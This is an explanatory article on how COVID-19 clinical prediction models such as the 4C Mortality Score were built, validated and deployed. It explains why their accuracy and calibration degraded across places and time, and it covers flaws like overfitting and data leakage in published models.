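# Reactive and proactive machine learning in health care: lessons from COVID-19 and why deployed models degrade

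## What is a clinical prediction model, and how do we know whether it works?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns data about a patient into a probability, either of having a disease now or of a later event such as death. Some are simple enough to calculate by hand. CURB-65, published in 2003, gives a patient with pneumonia points for confusion, blood urea, breathing rate, blood pressure and age, and a higher total means a higher risk of dying within 30 days. Others are built with machine learning, in which a computer works out from many past cases how the data relate to the outcome. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, prescribe the same tests for both kinds.

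During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built hundreds of models to diagnose patients or predict who would deteriorate, but few proved useful. The pandemic also disrupted models that hospitals were already using. In a 2022 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, Luo, Wunderink and Lloyd-Jones concluded that health care should move from "reactive" to "proactive" machine learning. To judge whether that follows, we need to know what it means for a model to work and what went wrong with these models.

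### From hospital records to the bedside

The 4C Mortality Score estimates the chance that an adult admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will die there. It is named after the Coronavirus Clinical Characterisation Consortium, the British research group behind it. In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) built the score from the records of 35,463 patients, 32.2% of whom died. The records were collected from 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales between 6 February and 20 May 2020.

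The team began with 41 candidate predictors, all measured on admission. It merged the separate long-term illnesses into a single count and dropped 13 variables that were too often missing, which left 21. Statistical selection cut these to eight: age, sex, number of long-term illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness, urea (a sign of kidney trouble) and C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation). Then came training. The team used logistic regression, which has the form

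log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of death, each x is a fact about the patient (for example, 1 for someone aged 80 or over and 0 for anyone younger), and each b is a weight. Training means finding the weights that best fit the deaths and survivals in the records. The team used a version of training that penalises large weights, so that chance patterns in the data affect the model less, and then scaled the weights into points that a doctor can add up.

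The total score ranges from 0 to 21. For example, a 72-year-old man has one long-term illness, breathes 24 times a minute and is fully alert. His oxygen saturation is 90%, his urea 8 mmol/L and his C-reactive protein 120 mg/L. He gets 6 points for age, 1 for sex, 1 for the illness, 1 for breathing rate, 2 for oxygen saturation, 1 for urea and 2 for C-reactive protein, for a total of 14.

A model usually does well on the patients it was trained on, so it needs to be tested on others. External validation is testing a finished model, without changing its weights, on patients from a different place or time. Knight and colleagues tested a mortality score on 22,361 patients who entered the study between 21 May and 29 June 2020. The predicted and observed death rates were both 30.1%. This was a fairly easy test, because the patients came from the same national study as those used to build the score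 and entered it in the weeks immediately after them. Riley and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, which is good performance in a population like the original one, from transportability, which is good performance in a different one. They add that no model is ever completely validated, because care and patients keep changing.

To turn a predicted risk into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the risk (or score) at which the doctor does something different. Among the validation patients, 1,650 (7%) scored 3 or less, and 20 of them (1.2%) died. A cut-off of 8 would put 29% of patients in the low-risk group, but 7.7% of them died. Doctors can't choose between these cut-offs from statistics alone, because the better one depends on what they mean to do with the low-risk group and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

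NHS England's *Interim Clinical Commissioning Policy* (2022) on remdesivir, an antiviral drug, shows a threshold in use. It describes patients who score 0 to 3 as highly likely to recover without the drug. The score is advisory, and the admitting consultant decides.

This last step, using a model in the routine care of current patients rather than testing it on stored records, is called deployment. The 4C team made deployment easy by keeping the score to simple addition, partly because protective equipment makes apps awkward to use at the bedside. Bigger models need a live connection to the hospital's records, which can be messy. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes one deployment in which engineers found around ten different variables for blood pressure alone.

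### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the C-statistic. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 4C score had an AUROC of 0.77 in its validation group. Knight and colleagues also trained a machine learning model on more variables, combining many small decision trees, and it reached 0.78.

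Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. The simplest summary is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the model's predictions. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimated risk, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimated risk. Because the ratio is an average, it can hide errors at particular levels of risk. Riley and colleagues test a model of death after a heart attack that has an O:E ratio of 1.01 but overestimates risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%. They think it could still be useful, because doctors' decisions in that setting depend on risks of around 5% to 10%, where the model is accurate.

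Calibration can worsen while discrimination stays the same, as an invented example shows. A model gives each of 1,000 patients a risk of death, and the risks add up to 200 expected deaths, but only 100 patients die. The O:E ratio is 100/200 = 0.5, so the model has overestimated risk by a factor of two. If the patients who die still rank above the survivors as often as before, the AUROC is unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all 1,000 predictions would bring the O:E ratio to 1 without changing the AUROC.

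Suppose a doctor gives a drug with serious side effects to everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more. The hospital chose this threshold because the drug does more good than harm only when a patient's risk is at least 20%. If the model overestimates every patient's risk by the same factor, a prediction of 20% now means a real risk of 10%. The doctor therefore treats patients with real risks between 10% and 20%, who should not get the drug. If the hospital checks only the AUROC, it will miss the problem because the AUROC is the same as last year. With an O:E ratio of 2, the model underestimates risk, and some patients who need the drug don't get it.

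*Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* (Maze, Williman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in New Zealand, applying the 4C score to the records of 2,319 admissions from January to May 2022. The score predicted that 15.5% of patients would die, but 6.3% did, an O:E ratio of about 0.4. The AUROC was 0.87, higher than in Britain. The cut-off for low risk was also much higher. In Britain in mid-2020, patients scoring 3 or less had a death rate of about 1% and made up 7% of the total. In New Zealand, patients scoring below 8 had a death rate of 0.9% and made up 55%. A doctor who used the British cut-off to decide who could safely go home would have kept many people in hospital unnecessarily.

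### What changed between 2020 and 2022

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model is applied to. COVID-19 caused a lot of it in two years.

| Date | What changed | What it meant for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Laboratory (PCR) tests were scarce, and hospitals rationed them | Records of confirmed cases missed many milder ones |
| 16 June 2020 | The British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators | The same patient on admission now had a better chance |
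| 8 December 2020 | Britain began vaccinating the public; the United States followed on 14 December | Patients with identical scores could differ in protection |
| 11 May 2021 | The World Health Organization classed Delta, a more contagious variant, as a variant of concern | Risk rose again, above all for the unvaccinated |
| 26 November 2021 | The World Health Organization did the same for Omicron, which dominated in many countries by January 2022 | Illness was milder on average, and more patients with a positive test were in hospital for something else |

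The 4C score mostly kept working in Britain after the dexamethasone announcement, even though its training data stop four weeks before it. Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, followed 76,588 patients from August 2020 to February 2021. Steroid use had risen from 12% of patients to 54%, and about 25% died, compared with 32% in the training data. (The paper's abstract gives 17%, which leaves out patients who went into intensive care or onto a ventilator before they died.) The AUROC was 0.78, and calibration held up well enough that the team saw no need to adjust the score, although it underestimated deaths in December 2020. The score's stability may have been partly luck, because steroids were lowering risk while Alpha, the variant then spreading in Britain, was probably raising it.

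### Three different failures

People often say that the pandemic's models "failed", and the word covers at least three different things.

Some models are flawed from the start. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 early models and recommended none for use. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, a judgement that a study's design makes its reported performance untrustworthy. One early model from Wuhan, the Xie score, had a reported AUROC of 0.98, but Knight and colleagues measured 0.73 on British patients. They suspect overfitting, in which a model trained on few patients learns accidents of that small group along with the real pattern. The 0.98 was probably never accurate, so the model could perform worse than reported even if conditions had not changed.

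Other models are sound where they were built and do not transfer to another place. Death rates in the four 4C risk groups give an idea of how much this varies:

| Patients | Score 0–3 | 4–8 | 9–14 | 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, May–June 2020 | 1.2% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 61.5% |
| Britain, August 2020–February 2021 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 63.9% |
| Southern Ontario, March 2020–June 2021 | 0% | 8.0% | 27.2% | 54.2% |
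| One Swiss hospital | 0% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 66.7% |

The Canadian figures, from *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients*, are close to the British ones. The Swiss figures, from *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score*, are far lower in the two middle groups, where most patients were. The highest Swiss group had only nine people, so its figure of 66.7% means little. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* reports worse results from seven Colombian emergency departments between March 2020 and September 2021, with an AUROC of 0.71 and inadequate calibration. The score still performed well in Britain during part of that period, so the passage of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

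Finally, a model can work in a hospital and then degrade there. Showing this requires results from the same setting before and after, so a bad result from somewhere new is not enough. The New Zealand study illustrates the difficulty. Its patients were in another country, most had had at least two vaccine doses, and Omicron was the main variant. Because both place and time had changed, we cannot tell how much of the 0.4 is due to each. Adding vaccination status to the score did not improve it, so vaccination is not clearly the explanation.

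Monitoring a model closely after deployment could catch degradation, but it is a poor remedy for a model that should never have been deployed.

### How many models reached patients

Most pandemic models were never deployed. In *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19*, Mann, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) searched for every AI application used in patient care and counted any documented use, however brief. They found 66, at a time when reviews had already identified hundreds of proposed models. Only 32 of the 66 were new. Hospitals and developers were already using 17 before the pandemic and applied them unchanged, and developers adapted another 17 from older products. The search will have missed applications whose use nobody documented, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that most models were never deployed.

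The pattern is older than COVID-19. Poddar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% or less of published clinical data tools are ever used in patient care. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, a survey by Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, suggests a higher figure. It followed up 109 articles, published between 1995 and 2020, that each presented a new model. Authors replied for 34 of them, and 17 of those reported use in practice. Researchers whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, so half is probably too high. More worryingly, only 4 of the 17 models in use had been externally validated.

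There is little good evidence on the 66 pandemic applications that reached patients. Mann and colleagues found no randomised trial of any of them, and only one study that measured an effect on patients' health. Only a minority of the pandemic's models were deployed and so could have failed in use, and for most of those nobody has measured whether patients did better or worse.

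## How did the models built during the pandemic perform on new patients?

Researchers tested a few dozen of the pandemic's models on new patients. Most ranked patients by risk less accurately than their developers had reported, and nearly all gave inaccurate probabilities in at least one test. At one London hospital, none of 22 models was consistently more useful than the patient's age or oxygen level alone. Researchers rarely measured how using the models affected patients.

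### The final count

Wynants and colleagues updated their review for two years. The last version, finished in July 2022, covers studies published up to 17 February 2021. It has 731 entries from 412 studies, up from 66 models early on. Each entry is one model in one study, so a model tested in three studies appears three times.

Of the 731 entries, 125 were diagnostic models, including 75 based on medical images, which Roberts and colleagues reviewed separately. The final analysis excludes the diagnostic models because ordinary tests for the virus had become widely available. The remaining 606 entries covered prognostic models, which predict what will happen to someone. Of these, 381 were new models and 225 were external validations of existing ones.

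The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 entries at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the 29 low-risk entries were new models. The other 22 were external validations, all from a single study of 411 patients. The most common faults were statistical, and many entries had several.

| Fault | Entries with it, out of 606 |
|---|---|
| Too few patients or events | 408 (67%) |
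| Incomplete or unsuitable measures of performance | 338 (56%) |
| Poor handling of missing data | 290 (48%) |
| No proper allowance for overfitting | 250 (41%) |
| No validation of any kind | 96 (16%) |

The median new model was built on data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the event it was meant to predict. For three quarters of the models meant for COVID-19 patients, the researchers published no calibration plot, so readers could not check the predicted probabilities against actual outcomes. About two thirds gave a chance of dying without specifying the period it covered. Some studies also left out patients who were still in hospital when data collection ended, which distorts the death rate.

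The reviewers found 151 entries whose only fault was in the analysis, and they think better statistics would have avoided it. That seems too optimistic where the fault was too few patients, since only more data would have fixed that. Still, researchers already knew how to avoid these mistakes before the pandemic.

The review singles out eight models with adequate performance and a low risk of bias. Four are the QCovid models, which estimate the British public's risk of hospital admission and death. The PRIEST score is for patients arriving at an emergency department. The other three are for patients admitted to hospital. Carr's model and the 4C Deterioration Model predict who will get worse, and the Xie model predicts death. Wynants and colleagues recommended all eight for further validation but did not recommend them for use.

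A model with a high risk of bias may still perform well, but checking this requires running it on other patients. Developers made this difficult for 262 of the 381 new models (69%) by not publishing the equation.

### Twenty-two models and the patient's age

In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) used the records of 411 consecutive adults admitted to University College Hospital in London with COVID-19 between 1 February and 30 April 2020. Of these patients, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, which the team defined as dying or needing more help with breathing than ordinary oxygen.

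The team rebuilt 22 models from their published descriptions and ran them on measurements taken at admission. Seventeen were new models for COVID-19, ten of them from China. The other five were older scores, such as CURB-65 for pneumonia and NEWS2, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. The team also tested single measurements as a benchmark.

| Predictor | Outcome predicted | AUROC |
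|---|---|---|
| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Xie model | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| REMS (older emergency score) | Death in hospital | 0.76 |
| Hu model | Death in hospital | 0.74 |
| Yan model | Death, no stated period | 0.58 |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 |
| Carr's model | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 |
| NEWS2 | Deterioration within 1 day | 0.78 |
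| Ji model | Deterioration within 10 days | 0.56 |

Predictions generally got worse as the period lengthened, so the task was easier for NEWS2 here than for oxygen saturation. When Knight and colleagues tested how well NEWS, the earlier version of the score, predicted death at any time during the hospital stay, its AUROC was only 0.65.

An AUROC does not tell a doctor whether a model is worth using. For that, Gupta and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a doctor rightly treats and subtracts a penalty for the ones treated needlessly:

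net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the event, and t is the decision threshold. Suppose 28% of patients will die, as in London, and a doctor would treat anyone whose risk is at least 20%. This doctor accepts four needless treatments for each useful one, so a needless treatment counts as a quarter as much harm as a useful one does good. Treating everybody gives a net benefit of 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.10. A hypothetical model that flags 90% of the patients who will die and does not flag 40% of the rest gives 0.252 − 0.108 = 0.144, which is better than treating everybody.

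Gupta and colleagues did this calculation for thresholds from 0 to 50%. No model consistently did better than age at predicting death, or better than oxygen saturation at predicting deterioration. This was true even after the team recalibrated each model to the London patients, which a hospital using the published version would not have done. Without recalibration, every COVID-19 model that produced a probability was poorly calibrated.

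With 115 deaths, the study could have missed a modest advantage of the Xie model over age alone. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.69 to 0.82 for the model and from 0.71 to 0.81 for age. The Xie model also requires lactate dehydrogenase, a blood measurement that doctors had ordered for only 183 of the 411 patients, so the team estimated the rest. The model might have performed better in a group with more complete measurements, but a model that requires a test most patients don't get is of limited use.

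The Xie model is on the list of eight because of this study, even though it did no better than age in it. Wynants and colleagues asked whether the model's performance was adequate and the measurement trustworthy, while Gupta and colleagues asked whether the model added anything to what a doctor can see when a patient arrives. Gupta and colleagues concluded that none of the 22 models should go into routine use.

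*Overcoming gaps*, a study of 36 hospitals in the American upper Midwest, reports a similar result for predictions of how long patients would stay. Its two models had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 in a 12-week test on new patients, but in practice they were only marginally better than using each hospital system's average stay.

### Tests in 27 countries

Testing a model at a single hospital cannot show how much its accuracy varies from place to place. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues made the largest attempt to measure this variation in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (2022). They obtained individual records for 46,914 (46,701 in the body of the paper) hospital patients in 18 countries who fell ill between November 2019 and April 2021. They sorted the records into 27 clusters, each a hospital, a country or a dataset, and tested eight of the more promising models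 in every cluster that had the necessary measurements. Death rates ranged from 4% in a Brazilian hospital to 47% in a Chinese one.

For each model, the team calculated the AUROC and O:E ratio in each cluster and then averaged them. They also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result would probably fall in one more cluster of the same kind. These are the four models that ranked patients best:

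| Model | Clusters | AUROC in developers' own validation | Average AUROC | Average O:E | Prediction interval for O:E | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.21–2.39 | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model | 24 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 | 0.50 |
| Xie model | 9 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.21–4.28 | 0.45 |
| Hu model | 16 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15–2.48 | 0.32 |

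The Xie model's average O:E ratio of 0.96 is close to 1 because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The next hospital to try the model might see anywhere from one-fifth to four times the number of deaths it predicts. The other intervals are nearly as wide, and all of them include both serious overestimates and serious underestimates. The small number of clusters probably accounts for some of the width, especially for the 4C score. But de Jong and colleagues also compared the models across countries and found none that was well calibrated in all of them.

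The calibration slope in the last column measures a different error. It is the number we would have to multiply the model's weights by to fit the new patients. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is what overfitting produces. For example, if the Hu model, with its slope of 0.32, gives two patients risks of 10% and 90%, their real risks are about 33% and 67%, assuming the model is right on average. Seven of the eight models had average slopes below 1. The exception was the 4C score, whose predictions were, if anything, not extreme enough.

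The Xie model has been tested on outside patients three times, with AUROCs of 0.73, 0.75 and 0.76. The tests are not fully independent, because de Jong and colleagues included the 411 London patients. The model's ability to rank patients was fairly stable across the tests, though well below the AUROC of 0.98 that its developers reported, but its calibration was not stable.

Nearly all of these patients were in rich or middle-income countries. Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, tried to test the models in poorer ones, using World Health Organization records from Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Guinea, India, Niger, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They started with 144 suitable models and could test four. They excluded 35 for a high risk of bias in the choice of patients or predictors, and 11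 because they could not get a full description even after writing to the developers. The other 94 needed measurements, such as scans and blood tests, that the records mostly lacked. Most hospitals in these countries could not have run such a model, however accurate it was.

The four remaining models ranked the 11,338 patients by risk fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84, but all four were badly calibrated. The model with the highest AUROC, which Zhang and colleagues built to predict death in hospital, had the worst calibration, and about 4.4 times as many patients died as it predicted. A hospital that chose among the three mortality models by AUROC would have picked the one that most underestimated the risk of death. The exact figures are uncertain because the records had large gaps (ICU admission was missing for 52% of patients), which the team filled with statistical estimates,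 but the missing data can't easily explain an error of more than fourfold.

The Wang clinical model was in both international studies, which makes it a useful test case. It uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease, and its developers built it from 296 patients in Wuhan, 19 of whom died. Its average AUROC was 0.77 in the first study and 0.76 in the second. Its average O:E ratio was 0.65 in the first and 1.32 in the second. Older people with heart disease were at greater risk everywhere, so the ranking carried over. How many of them died depended on the hospital, the treatment and who got a bed, and three facts about a patient cannot capture that. (The second ratio has a confidence interval from 0.82 to 2.12, so the model may have been about right on average in the poorer countries, though it varied greatly between them.)

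### Why the 4C Mortality Score held up better

The 4C Mortality Score had the highest average AUROC in the 18-country study, and it was the only one of the four leading models that performed at least as well there as in its developers' own validation. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* (2024) covers 242 COVID-19 scores, examines 49 in detail and rates five at low risk of bias. It recommends only the 4C score for clinical use, because of the number and variety of that score's validation studies.

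Wynants and colleagues rated the score less favorably. It is not among the seven new models they rated at low risk of bias, and they describe its calibration plot as hard to interpret. Both reviews used the PROBAST checklist, so a rating of "low" or "high" risk evidently depends a good deal on who fills in the checklist. The outside tests are better evidence of the score's performance than either rating.

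The score probably succeeded because it was developed on a large dataset. Knight and colleagues' data included 11,426 deaths, about 150 times as many as the median study in the Wynants review. Overfitting was unlikely because they had more than 100 deaths for each variable they considered and penalized large weights.

The variety of hospitals probably helped too. The records came from 260 hospitals, whereas every new COVID-19 model that Gupta and colleagues tested came from a single centre. A model trained in one hospital can learn patterns specific to that hospital's practices, such as whom it admits and when it orders a test, but many of these differences average out across 260 hospitals.

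For the 4C score, Knight and colleagues considered only predictors that had been measured in at least two thirds of patients, so that most hospitals could calculate it. Of the 22,361 patients in their validation group, 14,398 had every measurement the 4C score needs, while 1,753 had every measurement the Xie score needs. They estimated missing measurements from the patient's other data instead of excluding the patient, and the AUROC was almost the same either way (0.77).

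Knight and colleagues also ran 15 existing scores on their validation patients. The four made for COVID-19 had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.73. Some older pneumonia scores did better, with 0.74 for A-DROP and 0.76 for an extended version of CURB-65. So a hospital in the spring of 2020 might have done better to use an old pneumonia score than a new COVID-19 one. The 4C score beat all 15, but the validation patients came from the same study as the patients used to build it.

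A test in Birmingham makes the advantage look smaller. Adderley, Taverner and colleagues (2022), in *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19*, applied the 4C score to 1,040 patients from the city's hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.75. They also built their own model from the same patients, 288 of whom died. On 6,099 patients from an international dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.77 and good calibration. This is about as good as the 4C score, though the model was built with a thirtieth as many patients, all from a single hospital trust. A thousand patients, with enough deaths among them and careful statistics, can therefore be enough to produce a respectable model, at least for a population fairly similar to the original one.

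The 4C score's probabilities are not reliable everywhere. In the 18-country study, 29% fewer patients died than it predicted, and in New Zealand in 2022, about 60% fewer did. De Jong and colleagues want hospitals to recalibrate it before using it. The score needs measurements that are commonly available in British hospitals but not everywhere else. De Jong and colleagues could test it in only six of their 27 clusters because the others lacked these measurements, and it was not among the four models that Damen and colleagues could run, probably because it needs two blood tests.

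### Models running live

The tests described so far all used stored records. A model that runs live has to work with the patient's record as it is at that moment, when values may be late, missing or wrong. Few teams have published a comparison of a pandemic model's performance before and after it went live.

The most detailed study is *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, by Razavian, Major and colleagues (2020). The team worked at New York University's four hospitals and began by asking clinical leaders which prediction would change what doctors did. Predicting who had COVID-19 was no longer useful because test results came back within hours. The hospitals already had a general score for deterioration. Intensive care beds were going to patients who needed them at once, so a forecast of future need would not have changed much.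 The hospitals were short of ordinary beds, so the team predicted which patients would be safe for the next 96 hours. "Safe" meant that a patient would not die, be discharged to a hospice, need intensive care or heavy oxygen support, or return to the hospital after being sent home.

The team trained a complex model with 65 variables on patients from March and April 2020, then replaced it with a much smaller logistic regression that did almost as well. The smaller model went live on 15 May. Every half hour, the software gave each patient a score and a colour, ranging from green for those likely to be safe through orange to red. In the first ten days it made 109,913 predictions for 445 patients.

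On stored records the AUROC had been 0.95. Live, it was 0.87. The colours tell us more about what happened:

| Colour | Safe for 96 hours, stored records | Safe for 96 hours, live |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Orange | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Red | 7.9% | 23.5% |

Patients in every colour group did better than expected from the stored records, so the model had become too pessimistic within weeks. This is consistent with the improving outcomes at these hospitals at the time. Excess pessimism is the safer error for a tool meant to find people who can go home. The green label became more reliable, and it covered 68% of the predictions that turned out well, up from 53%. The drawback was in the red group, where nearly a quarter of predictions were too pessimistic.

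The fall in AUROC is harder to interpret, because the two tests differed in more than their dates. On stored records, the team made a prediction after each blood count, roughly once a day, while the live software made 48 a day. Easy cases also raised the 0.95. Heavy oxygen support was both an input to the model and one of the bad outcomes, so the outcome was easy to predict for a patient already on a ventilator. Without the periods when patients were on heavy oxygen support, the AUROC on stored records was 0.78. Fewer of the live patients needed such support (35%, against 46% before), so there were fewer easy cases, which probably explains part of the drop.

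Before doctors saw the scores, students and physicians checked the records of 30 patients with a green score. They agreed with the score in 23 cases. On average, the green score came about a day before the ward team's steps towards discharge, so the model could plausibly have shortened stays. In the three weeks after launch, staff opened 1,122 patient lists and 3,374 reports that showed the score. These figures measure how often the score was displayed, but not whether anyone went home sooner or came to harm.

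The Epic Deterioration Index was used on far more patients. It is a score, updated every 15 minutes, in the record software that Epic sells to many American hospitals. Over 100 hospitals had the index, and doctors used it widely for COVID-19 patients, although Epic had not built it for such patients and no outsider had evaluated it. Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, reviewed 392 COVID-19 admissions to an American academic hospital between March and May 2020. In 103 of those admissions, the patient died, went onto a ventilator or needed intensive care.

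The AUROC was 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported from three sites. At a high threshold, the index flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, typically a day after the first warning. But it flagged only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated. A lower threshold was meant to identify patients who were safe, but one in ten of the patients it classed as safe deteriorated.

Later work suggests that 0.79 is typical of the index but somewhat overstates its performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in March 2026, reports the same average across 542,983 hospital stays, most of them without COVID-19. But the index updates every 15 minutes, so a long stay produces thousands of readings, and measured performance depends on how researchers count them. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation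 of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and found acceptable discrimination when they counted every reading separately but poor discrimination when they counted each stay once. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, by the developers of a rival score, reports an AUROC of 0.80 for the index in COVID-19 patients, but 0.74 for warnings at least 24 hours ahead, which leave more time to act.

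Live tests of image-reading tools are rarer still. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed the use of a chest X-ray diagnostic tool across 12 American hospitals. In Singapore, a team installed a program at the national COVID-19 screening centre to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, the program was as accurate on live images as in earlier tests. It also moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue, which shortened the wait for a report. Faster reports improved how the centre worked, but they help a patient only if treatment also starts sooner.

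The evidence on deployment is limited even for these tools, which are among the best documented. The main New York results cover ten days, and the Epic study covers one hospital over ten weeks. Both measured how well a score predicted outcomes, but neither included a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors did not see the score. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to show doctors the predictions for a random selection of patients and hide them for the rest. The New York team was running such a trial when its paper appeared, with length of stay as the outcome.

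## Why did good results in papers not carry over to hospitals?

Most of the pandemic's models had problems before any hospital tried them. They did well in their developers' tests, but the test patients usually came from the same flawed dataset as the training patients. A flaw shared by both groups can improve the test results, and that improvement disappears when a hospital uses the model on its own patients.

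### Too few patients, or the wrong ones

Overfitting is the simplest reason. Suppose a team has 12 patients with COVID-19 and 50 yes-or-no measurements that have nothing to do with the disease, each positive in half of all people. Any one measurement has a 7% chance of being positive in at least nine of the 12 patients, so three or four of the 50 will look like signs of COVID-19. A model that relies on them will do well on these 12 patients and no better than guessing on the next 12. With 120 patients, each measurement has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being positive in at least 90, the same proportion.

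Wynants and colleagues list a Chinese diagnostic model that Wu's team trained on 11 blood measurements from 108 patients, only 12 of whom had COVID-19. The team reported an AUROC of 0.99 on another 107 patients, 61 of whom had COVID-19. Cases therefore made up 11% of the training group and 57% of the test group. Randomly dividing the same patients would not produce such a difference, so it is hard to know what the 0.99 measures. Yu's team reported a perfect score for identifying severe illness in children, but it tested its model on the same 105 children it had used for training, eight of whom were severely ill.

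The choice of controls (patients without the disease) matters as much as the number of cases. A diagnostic model has to separate people who have COVID-19 from people who are suspected of having it but don't. Gozes's team tested a CT scan model on Chinese patients with COVID-19 and American patients without it, and reported an AUROC of 0.996. Scanners and settings probably differed between the two countries, so a network could have scored this well by recognising where a scan came from.

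Wynants and colleagues also fault teams for leaving out patients who were still in hospital. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still on the ward. Without those 50, the death rate is 20%. The real rate is 35% if 25 of them die later, and 12% if only two do. The omission also makes the model's task too easy, because patients who die or recover quickly are the extremes, while those still in hospital are the doubtful cases that a doctor most needs help with. If the team leaves such patients out of the test data too, the test will not reveal the problem.

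An outcome can also reflect what doctors decided rather than how ill the patient was. DeCaprio's team wanted to find people at high risk from COVID-19 but had no suitable COVID-19 data, so it used the records of 1.5 million Americans to predict hospital admission for pneumonia and similar illnesses. Its three models had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81. But admission depends partly on who seeks care and whether there is a free bed. Models that predict intensive care or ventilation have the same weakness. If one hospital has a free bed and another is full, two equally sick patients can have different outcomes in the data, so the model's predictions partly reflect the supply of beds.

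### What was wrong with the imaging papers

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. The search covered January to early October 2020 and found 2,212 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 415, and reading the full texts left 319. The reviewers then excluded every paper that did not describe its methods well enough to be reproduced, which left 61. These counts are from the preprint; the journal version, published in 2021, has 62 papers in the final set. The reviewers judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

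The 258 papers rejected at the last step may include some good models. Roberts and colleagues say they were judging the documentation, and some of the rejected papers appeared in leading journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*. But a hospital can't check a model that nobody can rebuild. Of 215 rejected papers on deep learning, in which a network finds its own patterns in the images, 132 did not adequately explain how the team picked its final model.

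The 61 better-documented papers had these flaws:

| Flaw | Papers |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one respect | 54 of 61 |
| High risk of bias in the choice of patients | 45 of 61 |
| Tested only on data from the same source | 47 of 61 |
| Small children as the pneumonia controls | 16 of 61 |
| No published code | 48 of 61 |
| No age, sex or similar details for the training and test groups | 26 of 37 deep learning papers |
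| No confidence intervals | 23 of 37 deep learning papers |
| No calibration figures | 20 of 24 papers using older methods |

No paper had a low risk of bias. Seven had an unclear risk and the rest had a high one. The children in the table come from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays from patients aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network can separate the two groups by ribcage size. Papers that used the collection often did not mention the children's ages.

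Data leakage happens when information from the test set gets into training. Much of the leakage came from what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets, which were assembled from other public datasets and released under a new name. The person who assembled one did not realise that one of its component datasets already contained another. One team reported an external validation on a collection that included both of the datasets its model was trained on.

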